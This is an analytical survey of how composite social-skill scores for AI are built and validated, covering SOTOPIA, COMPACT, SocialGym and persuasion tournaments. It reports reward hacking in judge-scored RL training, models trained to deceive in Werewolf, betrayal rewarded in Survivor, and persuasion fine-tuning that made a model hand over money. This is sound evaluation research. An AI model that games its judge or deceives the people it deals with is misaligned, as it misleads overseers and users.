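The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses most of these choices. On weights, it mainly warns that people usually think of them as measures of importance, while in both kinds of mean they work as rates of exchange. Giving restraint a weight of 0.4 determines how much persuasion can offset a lapse, but doesn't make lapses unacceptable. Equal weights are also a judgment, and the handbook notes that they can hide the lack of any basis for choosing weights. They can also be unequal in practice. A tester who weights three persuasion tests and one restraint test equally gives persuasion three quarters of the total weight.

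The handbook says that neither mean is suitable when a gain on one component should never make up for a loss on another. It suggests a non-compensatory method that, in its basic form, uses only the order of the countries on each component. For AI systems, this method could rank a system first despite a very low score on one component. System A is ahead of System B on three of the four components, so with equal weights it would win even if its restraint score were zero. A floor fits the purpose better.

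The handbook also recommends that builders vary their own choices and report how far the rankings move. They can leave out components one at a time, change the scaling, try other weights and switch formulas. Systems A and B do badly on this check:

- Leaving out any one of the three abilities puts System B ahead on the plain average, while leaving out restraint gives System A a lead of 23 points.
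- Switching to the geometric mean lowers the weight on restraint at which System B takes the lead from about 0.26 to about 0.19. For any weight in between, the choice of formula alone decides which system wins.

A builder who published these results would show buyers that they can't rank the two systems without first deciding how much restraint matters. The handbook adds that a composite needs a sound account of what it measures, even if its ranking is robust.

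### How far the precedent helps

The HDI shows that a formative composite can be useful for decades without a settled formula. For instance, it is good at tracking change. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began.

Some of the Human Development Index's success depends on features that a social score for AI would lack. Most people value longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes, so hardly anyone disputes that each should count in a country's favour. There is no such agreement about persuasion, which can leave people better or worse off. Whoever writes the formula must decide whether to add it, subtract it or leave it out before choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

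The HDI's components also have familiar units, so Ravallion could express the trade-off as 51 cents for a year of life, and readers could see at once that something was wrong. A trade of 3.8 points of persuasion for one point of restraint is much harder to object to, because nobody knows what a point of either is worth.

*Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) lists the high correlation between the HDI's components among the standard criticisms of the index, because correlated components partly repeat one another. The same correlation keeps the ranking stable when the formula changes, as it did for StoreBench. Rankings on a social score won't necessarily be this stable, because a developer can train a system to be more persuasive without making it any more scrupulous.

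UNDP's treatment of the environment may be the more relevant precedent. The 2026 report introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, which UNDP publishes separately from the HDI. Countries with low and very high human development score almost the same on it (0.62 and 0.61). UNDP also adjusts the HDI for carbon emissions and material use, and reports the result alongside the original so readers can see how much the adjustment lowers a country's score.

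## SOTOPIA's overall score for language agents

SOTOPIA is a widely used test of social skill in language models. Its overall score is a plain average of seven scores, and the Human Development Index was also a plain average before 2010. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created SOTOPIA because many earlier tests of social intelligence in AI were fixed sets of questions, which a model could answer without interacting with anyone. Fred Moss's 1925 test for students had the same weakness. In SOTOPIA, models act out scenes with a partner and try to achieve private goals.

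### How the scoring works

In one scene, someone is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. The buyer has private instructions to pay $80, and the seller to get $90. Characters who are friends, relatives or romantic partners see each other's whole profile except for secrets, while strangers see none of it. The two take turns to speak, make a gesture, do something physical or stay silent, and the episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 generated the 40 characters and 90 scenes, which Zhou and colleagues checked by hand. Each scene is paired with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

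A judge, usually an LLM, then reads the episode and scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information the character gained |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept hidden what it wanted to hide |
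| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of social norms or laws |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Financial and other material gains or losses |

With these ranges, the overall score can run from −30/7 to 40/7, or about −4.3 to 5.7. Later papers don't all use the same ranges. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives material benefit a range of 0 to 10, which would make the overall range −25/7 to 45/7. This may only be a slip, since the paper refers readers to the original paper for the judge's instructions. But if a judge did add 5 points to every score for material benefit, the overall score would rise by 0.71, nearly twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in the original results, without any change in behaviour.

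The seven dimensions only partly match interpretation, persuasion, adaptation and restraint. Goal completion includes persuasion, but also bargaining and cooperation. Interpretation and adaptation have no scores of their own, although both help a character reach its goal. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners might work on a partner who values conformity, and an appeal to feelings might work better on a caring one. A low goal score could therefore mean that the model misread its partner, or that it understood but argued badly.

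Of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, social rules is the closest to ethical restraint, but none measures honesty directly. A character scores well on the secrets dimension by hiding its intentions, even if it intends to cheat. Believability requires a character to act according to its personality and values, so a model playing a habitual liar could earn points by lying.

### Stated and effective weights

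Each dimension has a stated weight of one seventh, or 14.3%. Its effective weight is the share of the differences in total scores that it accounts for, which depends on how much the systems differ on that dimension. If every student in a class gets full marks for attendance, attendance can't affect who comes top, whatever its share of the final grade.

The original results show how much the two kinds of weight can differ. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now historical. The averages and effective weights in this table were calculated from the published scores.

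| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | MPT | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 | 34.6% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 | 32.3% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 | 15.9% |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 12.8% |
| Material benefit | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 4.7% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.2% |
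| Secrets | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.5% |
| **Average** | **3.31** | **2.93** | **2.52** | **1.87** | |

To calculate an effective weight, divide the component's covariance with the total by the total's variance. (Covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together.) It is simplest to use the sum of the seven scores as the total:

1. The sums for the four models are 23.17, 20.53, 17.65 and 13.08. They differ from their mean by 4.56, 1.92, −0.96 and −5.53.
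2. The goal scores differ from their own mean by 1.73, 0.56, −0.51 and −1.79.
3. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives about 19.4.
4. Squaring the differences in the first step and adding them gives about 56.0.
5. The effective weight of goal completion is 19.4/56.0, or about 35%.

The seven effective weights add to 100%. The weight for secrets is negative because models with higher totals tended to be slightly worse at keeping secrets, which brought the totals a little closer together.

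Goal completion and believability account for two thirds of the differences in the overall score, while social rules and secrets account for almost none. The models' scores on social rules differ by at most 0.04 on a ten-point scale. Putting every dimension on a scale from 0 to 1, as UNDP does with its measures, wouldn't change their relative influence, because all seven scales are already ten points wide. Rescaling each dimension so that the models' scores are equally spread out would give social rules more influence, but it would also magnify differences too small to mean much.

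These effective weights apply only to these four models, and they would change if the pool included a model that often broke rules. Ethical components can also vary a lot. In ImpactBench, another benchmark with an overall grade, avoiding harm is the component that varies most.

The formula still penalizes rule-breaking, even though the effective weight of social rules is near zero. Suppose a model matched GPT-4 on everything else but averaged −5 on social rules, halfway to the worst possible score. Its overall score would be 2.61, substantially below GPT-4's 3.31, but it would still rank above Llama-2, which hardly broke any rules. SOTOPIA's average has no floor or other device to limit how much high scores on some dimensions can make up for low scores on others.

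The other five dimensions all put the four models in the same order. As with StoreBench, this makes the ranking stable, and leaving out social rules and secrets wouldn't change it. The agreement could also mean that the overall score just measures general ability. Llama-2's results are some evidence against this, because it scored well below GPT-3.5 despite matching or beating it on several standard language benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 had less training on human feedback.

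### How far the judge agrees with people

Zhou and colleagues asked crowdworkers to score a sample of 200 episodes and compared their ratings with GPT-4's. When models played the characters, the correlations were:

- 0.71 for goal completion
- 0.62 for material benefit
- 0.56 for relationship
- 0.45 for believability
- 0.33 for knowledge
- 0.33 for social rules
- 0.22 for secrets

GPT-4's scores and the crowdworkers' scores share about half their variance for goal completion, but only 11% for social rules and 5% for secrets. The last two correlations may be low partly because nearly all the scores are close to zero, leaving little variation. But GPT-4 was also often more lenient than people about rule-breaking and leaked secrets, giving higher scores on both dimensions. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately among themselves, so their scores are an imperfect standard too.

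Believability and knowledge matter more for the overall score, with a combined effective weight of 48%, and GPT-4 did not agree closely with people on either. But Zhou and colleagues report that human ratings of the four models showed a similar trend, so the order of the models may be sound even if GPT-4 is often wrong about individual conversations.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at honesty more directly in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. They had 290 people talk with an AI agent whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. Some negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. Others dealt with an agent that had a reason to mislead them, such as a sales agent that could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. For these deception scenes, Cohen and colleagues used SOTOPIA's seven dimensions separately and added an eighth score for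 truthfulness.

In some conversations, the participants could see parts of the AI's reasoning. In two of the three deception scenes, this raised the truthfulness score given by an LLM judge but lowered the one given by the participants. The participants may have been wrong, because watching an AI consider whether to mislead them could make them distrust an honest answer. The method also provides no significance tests for individual effects. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that an LLM judge's honesty score can substitute for measuring users' trust.

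The same study casts doubt on whether simulated partners, which most SOTOPIA evaluations use, predict results with people. In the sales scene, showing the AI's reasoning lowered the judge's truthfulness score when a language model played the customer but raised it when a person did.

### People and GPT-4 in the hardest scenes

Zhou and colleagues also recruited people to play the 20 tasks most difficult for GPT-4. The participants had 40 conversations with GPT-4 and 20 with one another, without knowing which kind of partner they had. People playing against GPT-4 scored 5.95 for goal completion, compared with GPT-4's 4.85. They scored −0.60 for social rules, while GPT-4 broke none and scored 0.

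The overall scores are 2.68 for the people and 2.59 for GPT-4, which looks like a tie. Before the total is divided by seven, the people scored 1.10 points higher than GPT-4 on goals, 0.60 lower on rules and 0.15 higher on the other dimensions combined. Their rule-breaking cancelled more than half of their advantage on goals. The average penalised the rule-breaking, but a reader who saw only the average would not know that the people did better on goals and worse on rules.

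Only the difference in goal completion was statistically significant, and a few bad episodes could explain the −0.60 score. People playing against other people scored −0.10. These results do not justify concluding that people in general are less scrupulous than GPT-4.

The conversations suggest why people reached more of their goals. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so any further bargaining pushed the price above its target. People started at around $400 and often settled below $454. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people tended to insist on their choice. Insisting earns a higher score for goal completion, but it is not always the better social behaviour, and a friend might well prefer GPT-4's approach.

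### Training agents on the scores

Researchers soon began to use SOTOPIA's scores to train models as well as to test them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system gives each of the model's replies a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The choice of dimensions matters more in training than in testing, because a poor choice then changes how the model behaves and doesn't just risk misleading a buyer.

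*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rewards for goal completion, relationship and knowledge. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much each utterance had contributed to the result. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 for goal completion earned 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. Yu and colleagues calculated the rewards for relationship and knowledge in the same way, put all three on a common scale and averaged them. A separate model then learned to predict this average from the conversation so far, and its predictions served as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B.

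They chose relationship and knowledge because these seemed to help the model achieve its goals. In the hard scenes, GPT-4o gave the model trained on all three dimensions 7.81 for goal completion and a model trained on goals alone 7.21, a difference of 0.60. But human raters gave the two models 5.89 and 5.80, a difference of only 0.09.

This is a possible sign of reward hacking, or getting a higher score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Yu and colleagues reject that explanation because the model also improved with five different partners and five different judges. The human ratings partly support them, showing an improvement of 0.48 points over SOTOPIA-π, an earlier training method, compared with 0.97 in GPT-4o's ratings. Much of the progress seems real, but the case for combining three dimensions rests mostly on GPT-4o's ratings.

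Yu and colleagues' main tables leave out the scores for secrets, social rules and material benefit, though the full results are in an appendix. Readers can calculate only the sum of the three missing scores from the averages in the main tables, about 0.8 for the new model and 0.5 for SOTOPIA-π. The new model's sum could have been higher because it broke fewer rules, or because it made more money while breaking more rules. Yu and colleagues report that the model was still safe in separate tests.

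In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on progress towards the goal, with adjustments for length and format. The results show that the goal score and the overall score can move in opposite directions. One version of the model replied without reasoning, and another first analysed what its partner wanted. In the hard scenes, the second version scored higher for goal completion (7.28 compared with 7.08) but much lower overall (2.80 compared with 3.40). Its other six scores must have been about 4.4 points lower in total, but the published comparison doesn't show which ones were lower.

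Wang, Li and colleagues also had people compare conversations from their final model with those from other methods. The comparison covered goals, relationship and material benefit, and the final model did better on all three. The comparison did not cover social rules or secrets, two of the dimensions on which GPT-4 had agreed least with people.

Their best evidence comes from testing the trained models outside SOTOPIA, on NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games in which a program can count the profit without a judge's opinion. With no further training, the Qwen model's average profit in a buying and selling game rose from 11.90 to 17.94, and its win rate rose from 38% to 55%. The training evidently taught some real bargaining skill. This is evidence of criterion validity for the goal score, but not for the parts of the average that concern rules or secrets.

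Wang, Chong and colleagues use the dimensions other than goal completion as penalties. Their model writes a strategy before each reply. A judge predicts how well the strategy would achieve the goal, on a scale from 0 to 5, and subtracts one or two points for each of the other six dimensions it would violate. This discourages violations, but a high goal score can still make up for them. A strategy that would fully achieve the goal while breaking a social rule can score 5 − 1 = 4, the same as one that violates nothing but falls slightly short of the goal.

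When Wang, Chong and colleagues removed this part of the reward, the overall score in the hard scenes fell from 3.69 to 3.18, a total loss of 3.6 points across the seven dimensions. Goal completion and relationship account for 0.9 of those points, so the other five dimensions lost about 2.7. The reward for achieving the goal contains no penalties for rule-breaking, yet removing it lowered the total for the same five dimensions by about 2.3 points, so the 2.7-point loss may not be due to the missing penalties. Without separate scores for these five dimensions, we can't tell how much the penalties helped.

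They also tested the judge used in training by making trivial changes to each of 50 conversations, such as adding a space or replacing a single word. The goal scores for the altered versions had variances of up to 0.6, or a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of this noise from a final result, but during training the model receives a reward for each reply.

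### Rewarding all seven dimensions

One obvious remedy is to combine all seven scores into one reward, as Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did in *One Model, All Roles*, with GPT-5 as the judge. They trained a single model on conversations in which it played both characters. The trained model did moderately better than two comparison models, but they left secrets and material benefit out of the results because every model scored close to zero on them.

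This is the effective-weight problem again. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the expected reward. If it scores zero for secrets in every conversation, that dimension gives it nothing to learn from, whatever its stated weight. The dimension may still deter the model from leaking secrets, since it would lose points if it started to. How well this works depends on the judge noticing the leaks, which is where GPT-4 was weakest.

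Jiang and colleagues also scored the model on five skills that were not part of the reward, including empathy, persuasion and seeking compromise, and found that it improved more on these than on SOTOPIA's own dimensions. In one example, the trained model proposes fried chicken for dinner tonight and promises its partner a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. This may be a fair compromise, but the episode ends before the promise can be kept, so the model would get the same reward whether or not the promise was sincere.

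The same training method also taught a model to deceive. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues used the party game Werewolf, in which a few players hide their identity and try to get the others voted out. The reward depended mainly on which team won. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity 59% of the time, compared with 35% for those voted out earlier. Lying is part of the game, so this isn't misconduct, but it shows that this literature uses "social intelligence" to mean compromise in one setting and deception in another, depending on what earns the reward.

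### What later papers report

Most later papers treat the goal score as the most important. *SAVOIR* (2026) calls goal completion the primary metric of the seven. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) bases its main claim on having the highest goal score, but also reports the average of all seven dimensions.

*SocialRL* (2026) reports goal completion and relationship as separate scores. Its results for earlier training methods show why this is useful. Averaged over four partners in the hard scenes, Yu and colleagues' method scored higher than a method called SDPO on goal completion (5.09 compared with 4.35) but lower on relationship (1.79 compared with 1.95). A buyer might choose Yu and colleagues' method for an agent that makes a single sale, but SDPO for one that needs to keep customers.

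In *SocialRL*, the goal score for Yu and colleagues' method ranged from 4.34 to 6.92, depending on its partner. With one partner, it scored lower than a model trained only to imitate example conversations. Zhou and colleagues had already found that a weak partner lowers a model's results, because many scenes need cooperation from both sides. A SOTOPIA score therefore depends on the partner and judge as well as the model, and scores from different papers are comparable only if the partner and judge are the same.

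### The case for SOTOPIA's design

Zhou and colleagues have a good defence against much of this criticism. They published all seven scores for every model, so anyone can recalculate the total or ignore it. They also reported that all four models sometimes leaked secrets and broke norms, GPT-4 as much as the others, and gave this as a reason for looking at several dimensions. It was other researchers who later made a habit of reporting only a goal score and an average.

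Zhou and colleagues score social rules and secrets from −10 to 0 because they regard keeping rules and secrets as a baseline, so a model can lose points for a breach but can't earn any for behaving normally. This makes sense, since nobody should earn points for social skill by not stealing. On this view, a tiny effective weight for these scores is a good sign, since it means that all the models usually met the baseline.

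But if keeping the rules is a baseline, a model that falls below it should fail, however many goals it achieves. An overall average instead lets high goal scores make up for broken rules. Averaging over hundreds of episodes also hides how serious the breaches were. A score of −0.07 for social rules could mean that every hundred episodes included seven minor breaches scored −1 each, or one serious breach scored −7. A tester would need to report how many episodes contained a serious breach to distinguish a tactless model from a dangerous one.

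## Tests of whether AI systems have a single social skill

Zhou and colleagues built SOTOPIA's overall score by choosing seven dimensions and averaging them. Other researchers instead let models compete in many social situations, record which models do better, and check whether a single number per model can account for the outcomes. If it can, one trait might explain success in all of the situations, as the reflective reading of a social score assumes. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) tried this with eight language models in *Communicate-Predict-Act*.

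### The COMPACT tournament

Their method, COMPACT, takes its name from the three stages of each round. Players first send one another short messages in pairs. Each player then privately predicts what the others will do, and finally they all act at the same time. The models ranged from Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), to Kimi-K2, with about a trillion. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best known of the eight. They played five games:

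- **Coalition:** players form a group and have to agree on how to divide what it earns.
- **Scheduler:** players have to settle on one option, although they rank the options differently, and failing to agree is the worst result for everyone.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** players draw on a shared resource that lasts only if they hold back.
- **Survivor:** players have lives and ammunition, and each tries to be the last one standing.
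- **HUPI:** each player picks a number, and the highest number that nobody else picked wins.

Each game had versions for two to five players, and Shoresh and colleagues ran 928 matches in all. They also gave each game two background stories (Survivor was a fight between either cowboys or pirates) to check how much the wording affected the results.

They rated the models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If model i has rating wᵢ and model j has rating wⱼ, the probability that i earns more reward than j is:

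P = 1 / (1 + 10^((wⱼ − wᵢ)/400))

The formula gives two systems with equal ratings a 50% chance each of doing better. GPT-5 finished first with 1603 and Mistral Small 3 last with 1420, so GPT-5 has a 74% chance of doing better than Mistral. In the actual matches, Mistral did better about a quarter of the time, as the ratings imply.

Shoresh and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the ratings predicted results in general. AUC is the probability that a model that won one randomly chosen comparison had better predicted odds of winning than a model that lost another. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

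| What the prediction uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating per model, adjusted for each game | 0.69 |
| One to seven hidden skills per model | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Behaviour during the match, same weights in every game | 0.75 |
| Behaviour during the match, different weights for each game | 0.82 |

An AUC as low as 0.67 was almost inevitable because the models are so close in strength. Even if the published ratings were exactly right and every pair of models met equally often, the AUC would be only about 0.64, because the results of matches between near-equals are close to random.

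The better evidence for a single number is that predictions barely improved when Shoresh and colleagues let each model have up to seven hidden skills, each of which could matter more in some games than in others. On average, about 84% of pairs of models also ranked in the same order within a game as they did overall. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5 coming only fourth in Scheduler, where players have to compromise.

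Still, a second skill would be hard to detect with only eight models and five games. All five games also score only the player's reward, so a quality that brings no reward, such as refusing to cheat, could not have appeared as a second skill even if the models differed widely on it.

### What the players did during the matches

Shoresh and colleagues also measured how the models behaved in each match. They measured how accurately each player predicted the others' actions, and how accurately the others predicted that player's. They calculated assertiveness from how much a player's moves disadvantaged the others, using measures such as the share of a fishery it took. An LLM judge read the conversations and the players' private reasoning, and scored how much each player influenced the others, how easily others influenced it, how far ahead it planned and how well it learned from earlier rounds.

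These measures accounted for results better than the ratings did, even for models that the researchers had not used to fit the weights. Influence and predictability mattered most, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and skill at predicting others mattered least. Players who were easy to influence tended to do worse. Once the formula included the behaviour measures, adding the model's identity raised the AUC by only about 0.02.

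The measures don't really predict the results, because both come from the same matches. The judge assigns the influence score after reading what the other players went on to decide, so the score may partly reflect how the match turned out. Skill at predicting others is a plain count of correct guesses, so it doesn't have this advantage. This may partly explain why influence came out ahead. The judge's scores are also rough. On a scale from 0 to 3, a second judge gave exactly the same score only 54% of the time.

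Assertiveness was important in all five games, but it helped players in some and hurt them in others. This result doesn't depend on a judge. With one set of weights for every game, these effects largely cancel out, and assertiveness looks less important than it is. Letting the weights vary by game raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.82. Using one set of weights for S creates the same problem, because the pushiness that helps a sales agent could make a mediator useless.

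The models behaved fairly consistently across games, more so than the small differences in their ratings might suggest. A model's profile of behaviour correlated at 0.27 with its own profile in other games, and at about zero with the profiles of other models. When Shoresh and colleagues averaged over all the games, the correlation between a model's profiles under the two background stories rose to 0.8. Their data therefore support both a rough single ranking and a stable profile for each model.

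The ranking depends on the paper's definition of social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives while dealing with others, which it measures by reward alone. Survivor is designed to test both alliances and betrayal, and a player who wins by betraying an ally gains as much as one who wins honestly.

Their defence is that pursuing reward can produce honesty and cooperation, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheats. The finding that predictable players did better fits this argument. But the models carry no memory from one match to the next, so they can't gain a reputation for betrayal across matches, and the last player left in Survivor has no opponents who could punish it.

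### Social skill or general ability

A single rating could also reflect general ability. Shoresh and colleagues tried to rule this out by rerunning the games without the communication stage. The differences between the models shrank considerably, which they take as a sign that the games measure more than analytic skill. This is reasonable evidence, but general ability may matter more when players have to talk. In both model families with two entries, the larger model did better than the smaller one, although Kimi-K2 came only fourth.

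In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games, in which the rules decide the outcome and no judge is needed, and compared the models' ratings with their scores on other benchmarks. The overall rating correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.89 with ToMBench, a written test of what characters in stories know and believe. In games with hidden roles, where players talk at length to find out who is on which side, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU-Pro and 0.90 with ToMBench. In simple matrix games, nearly all of them without any talking, they were 0.56 and 0.38.

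Results followed general ability most closely in the games with the most conversation. This weakens the argument from the silent version of COMPACT, since removing the conversation may remove much of the advantage of general ability. The ten models also differ greatly in size, from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, which makes high correlations with general ability more likely.

The overall rating correlated only weakly with two privacy tests, ConfAIde (0.17) and PrivacyLens (0.28), which check whether a model recognises when sharing someone's personal information would be wrong. These are the study's closest equivalent to a test of restraint. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before it is clearly different from zero, so a modest relationship is possible, but there is no evidence that a model that wins social games can be trusted with personal information.

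Secret-keeping during the games showed a different pattern, which reporting only who won would miss. He and colleagues measured how often models kept a secret word or location out of their public statements. This rate correlated with PrivacyLens scores at 0.76 in one game and 0.65 in the other, but with tests of general knowledge at no more than 0.51.

No model was best at everything. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, ranked last overall but came first in three games. One was the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular action, so erratic play may have helped. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing the loyal side in Resistance, a game about finding hidden saboteurs, but only average as a saboteur. Still, a plain average of the five families of games put the models in almost the same order as the overall rating (a correlation of 0.96). As with StoreBench,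 the overall score is stable but doesn't show differences that matter for particular uses.

### Factor models of benchmark scores

Researchers have also applied factor analysis, which psychologists use on human tests, to AI benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. This result is consistent with a general ability, but the factor could reflect anything that raises all the scores together, including model size.

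*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that appeared as a preprint in February 2026, analyzes the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions, on topics such as logic, counting and sarcasm detection. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the question sets shared, and the next for 16%. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 47% of the variation in the first factor. Kearns concludes that the general ability this factor supposedly represents is largely a stand-in for size.

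Kearns then built a model in which size influences the abilities directly. Three factors replaced the dominant one. The first (41% of the shared variance) covered simple counting and parsing, the second (36%) covered reasoning and tasks that need some intuition about meaning, and the third (14%) covered problems with many steps.

Kearns attributes much of this improvement to including size, but the thesis's results point to the logistic transformation that the new model also applied to the scores. This transformation stretches the scale near its ends. On a four-option test, for example, a rise from 75% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 75%. When Kearns used the transformed scores but left size out, nearly the same three factors appeared, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So whether these data show one big ability or three smaller ones depends mainly on how the scores are scaled.

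Model size explains only part of the correlation between the question sets. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation might come from differences in the quality of the models' training data, or from a general ability that size measures only roughly.

None of the 19 question sets involves dealing with another person, so the thesis can't show whether social skills would form a factor of their own. But it does show that, for a convincing test, researchers would have to give the same models several social tests and several general ones, adjust for model size, and check whether scores on the social tests still correlated with one another. They would also have to show that the result did not depend on how they scaled the scores.

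### Persuading and resisting persuasion

If social skill were a single thing, models that are good at persuading should also be good at resisting persuasion. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) tests this with a game about money. One model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and the other plays a savvy consumer who has won $100 in a lottery and wants to keep it. They talk for up to ten turns, and a third model records any money the consumer hands over. Eight models played both roles across 280 games, and each received a separate rating for each role.

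| | Persuasion | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1393 | 1600 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1390 | 1646 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 1502 |
| Qwen3 Next | 1354 | 1550 |

The rank correlation between models' ratings for persuading and for resisting persuasion was only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, and GPT-5.2's ranks were the reverse. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two skills are largely independent and that social influence is not a single capability.

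Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The rank correlation of 0.33 is not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Ranking also exaggerates small differences, since only three points separate the fourth-best persuader from the sixth. The correlation between the ratings themselves is 0.63, but it depends on Mixtral and Qwen3 Next, which did badly in both roles. Among the other six models, the rank correlation is −0.54. General weakness may hurt a model in both roles, while the two skills may be largely unrelated among stronger models, but confirming this would take many more models.

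*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect a low correlation. It reports 1,049 matches of a similar game among 15 models. Every model played every other in both roles, which made it possible to separate the effect of the model that asked for money from the effect of the model that held it. The holder accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money was transferred, and the asker for 2%. Without the most extreme models, the figures were 22% and 4%.

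If models hardly differ in how much they can extract, chance accounts for much of the difference in their persuasion scores, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A small spread in persuasion scores also reduces their influence on a composite. In Sakhawat and Sadab's results, a plain average of the two ratings would effectively weight resistance at about 73% and persuasion at 27%.

Resistance may be more a disposition than a social skill. In the larger tournament, the holders that lost least were mostly those that refused the first request, and two of the three that gave away almost nothing refused it nearly every time. A model that refused everyone, including people with a good case, would get the top score. But in Sakhawat and Sadab's analysis of individual games, asking for proof was associated with keeping the money and outright refusal was slightly associated with losing it, which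 suggests that resistance involves some skill.

Training a model to persuade can also make it easier to persuade. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never had to decline anything. As a holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money, while the trained model gave away 84%. None of the conversations was meant to weaken the model, and a standard safety test would probably have missed the change, because nobody in the game asks for anything forbidden. A developer who trains a model to raise its persuasion score could therefore make it much easier to exploit, and a composite score that leaves out resistance would reflect only the improvement in persuasion.

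### Predicting a reaction and choosing a reply

*PerSo* tests models on 200 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Each post comes with one reply that earned this credit and one that did not. In its prediction task, the model receives the post and one reply, and chooses among four descriptions of what the poster will then believe, feel or intend. In its selection task, the model receives both replies and must pick the one that earned credit.

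Based on the published results, models with higher average accuracy on the prediction questions were generally more accurate on the selection task, with a correlation of about 0.60 across the 15 models and settings. Some of the 15 are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 15 separate models. Larger models within a family also tended to do better on both tasks, so general ability may again be a common cause.

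DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest exception. Of three DeepSeek models, it was the best at predicting beliefs, emotions and intentions but the worst at choosing the successful reply, scoring 62% against the top score of 69%. *PerSo* treats this as evidence that a model can be better at one skill without being better at the other. With only 200 posts, though, a seven-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

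The selection task has a shortcut, because successful replies were on average 56% longer than unsuccessful ones. Always picking the longer reply gets 65.5% right, which is better than four of the 15 results, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, reached 76%, so only a fairly small part of the score could reflect an understanding of the particular person. Choosing between two replies is also easier than writing a persuasive one, and neither task measures whether a model can change anyone's mind. Measuring that requires experiments on people.

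The correlation of 0.60 is also compatible with COMPACT's finding that skill at predicting others contributed little to success. Prediction and persuasion may rise together across models of very different sizes because both improve with general ability, but a player can still influence others within a single match without predicting their next move.

### When one component depends on another

The researchers in these studies measured the two skills separately, but some benchmarks give credit for one skill only if the model also shows another. In *Can Agents Read the Room?*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed models in 240 scenes based on the television series Friends, with pictures showing the characters' faces and posture. One task is to adapt to the other characters. For example, a character called Ryan has to notice Emily's hesitation, short answers and averted eyes, and word his questions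 more tightly in response.
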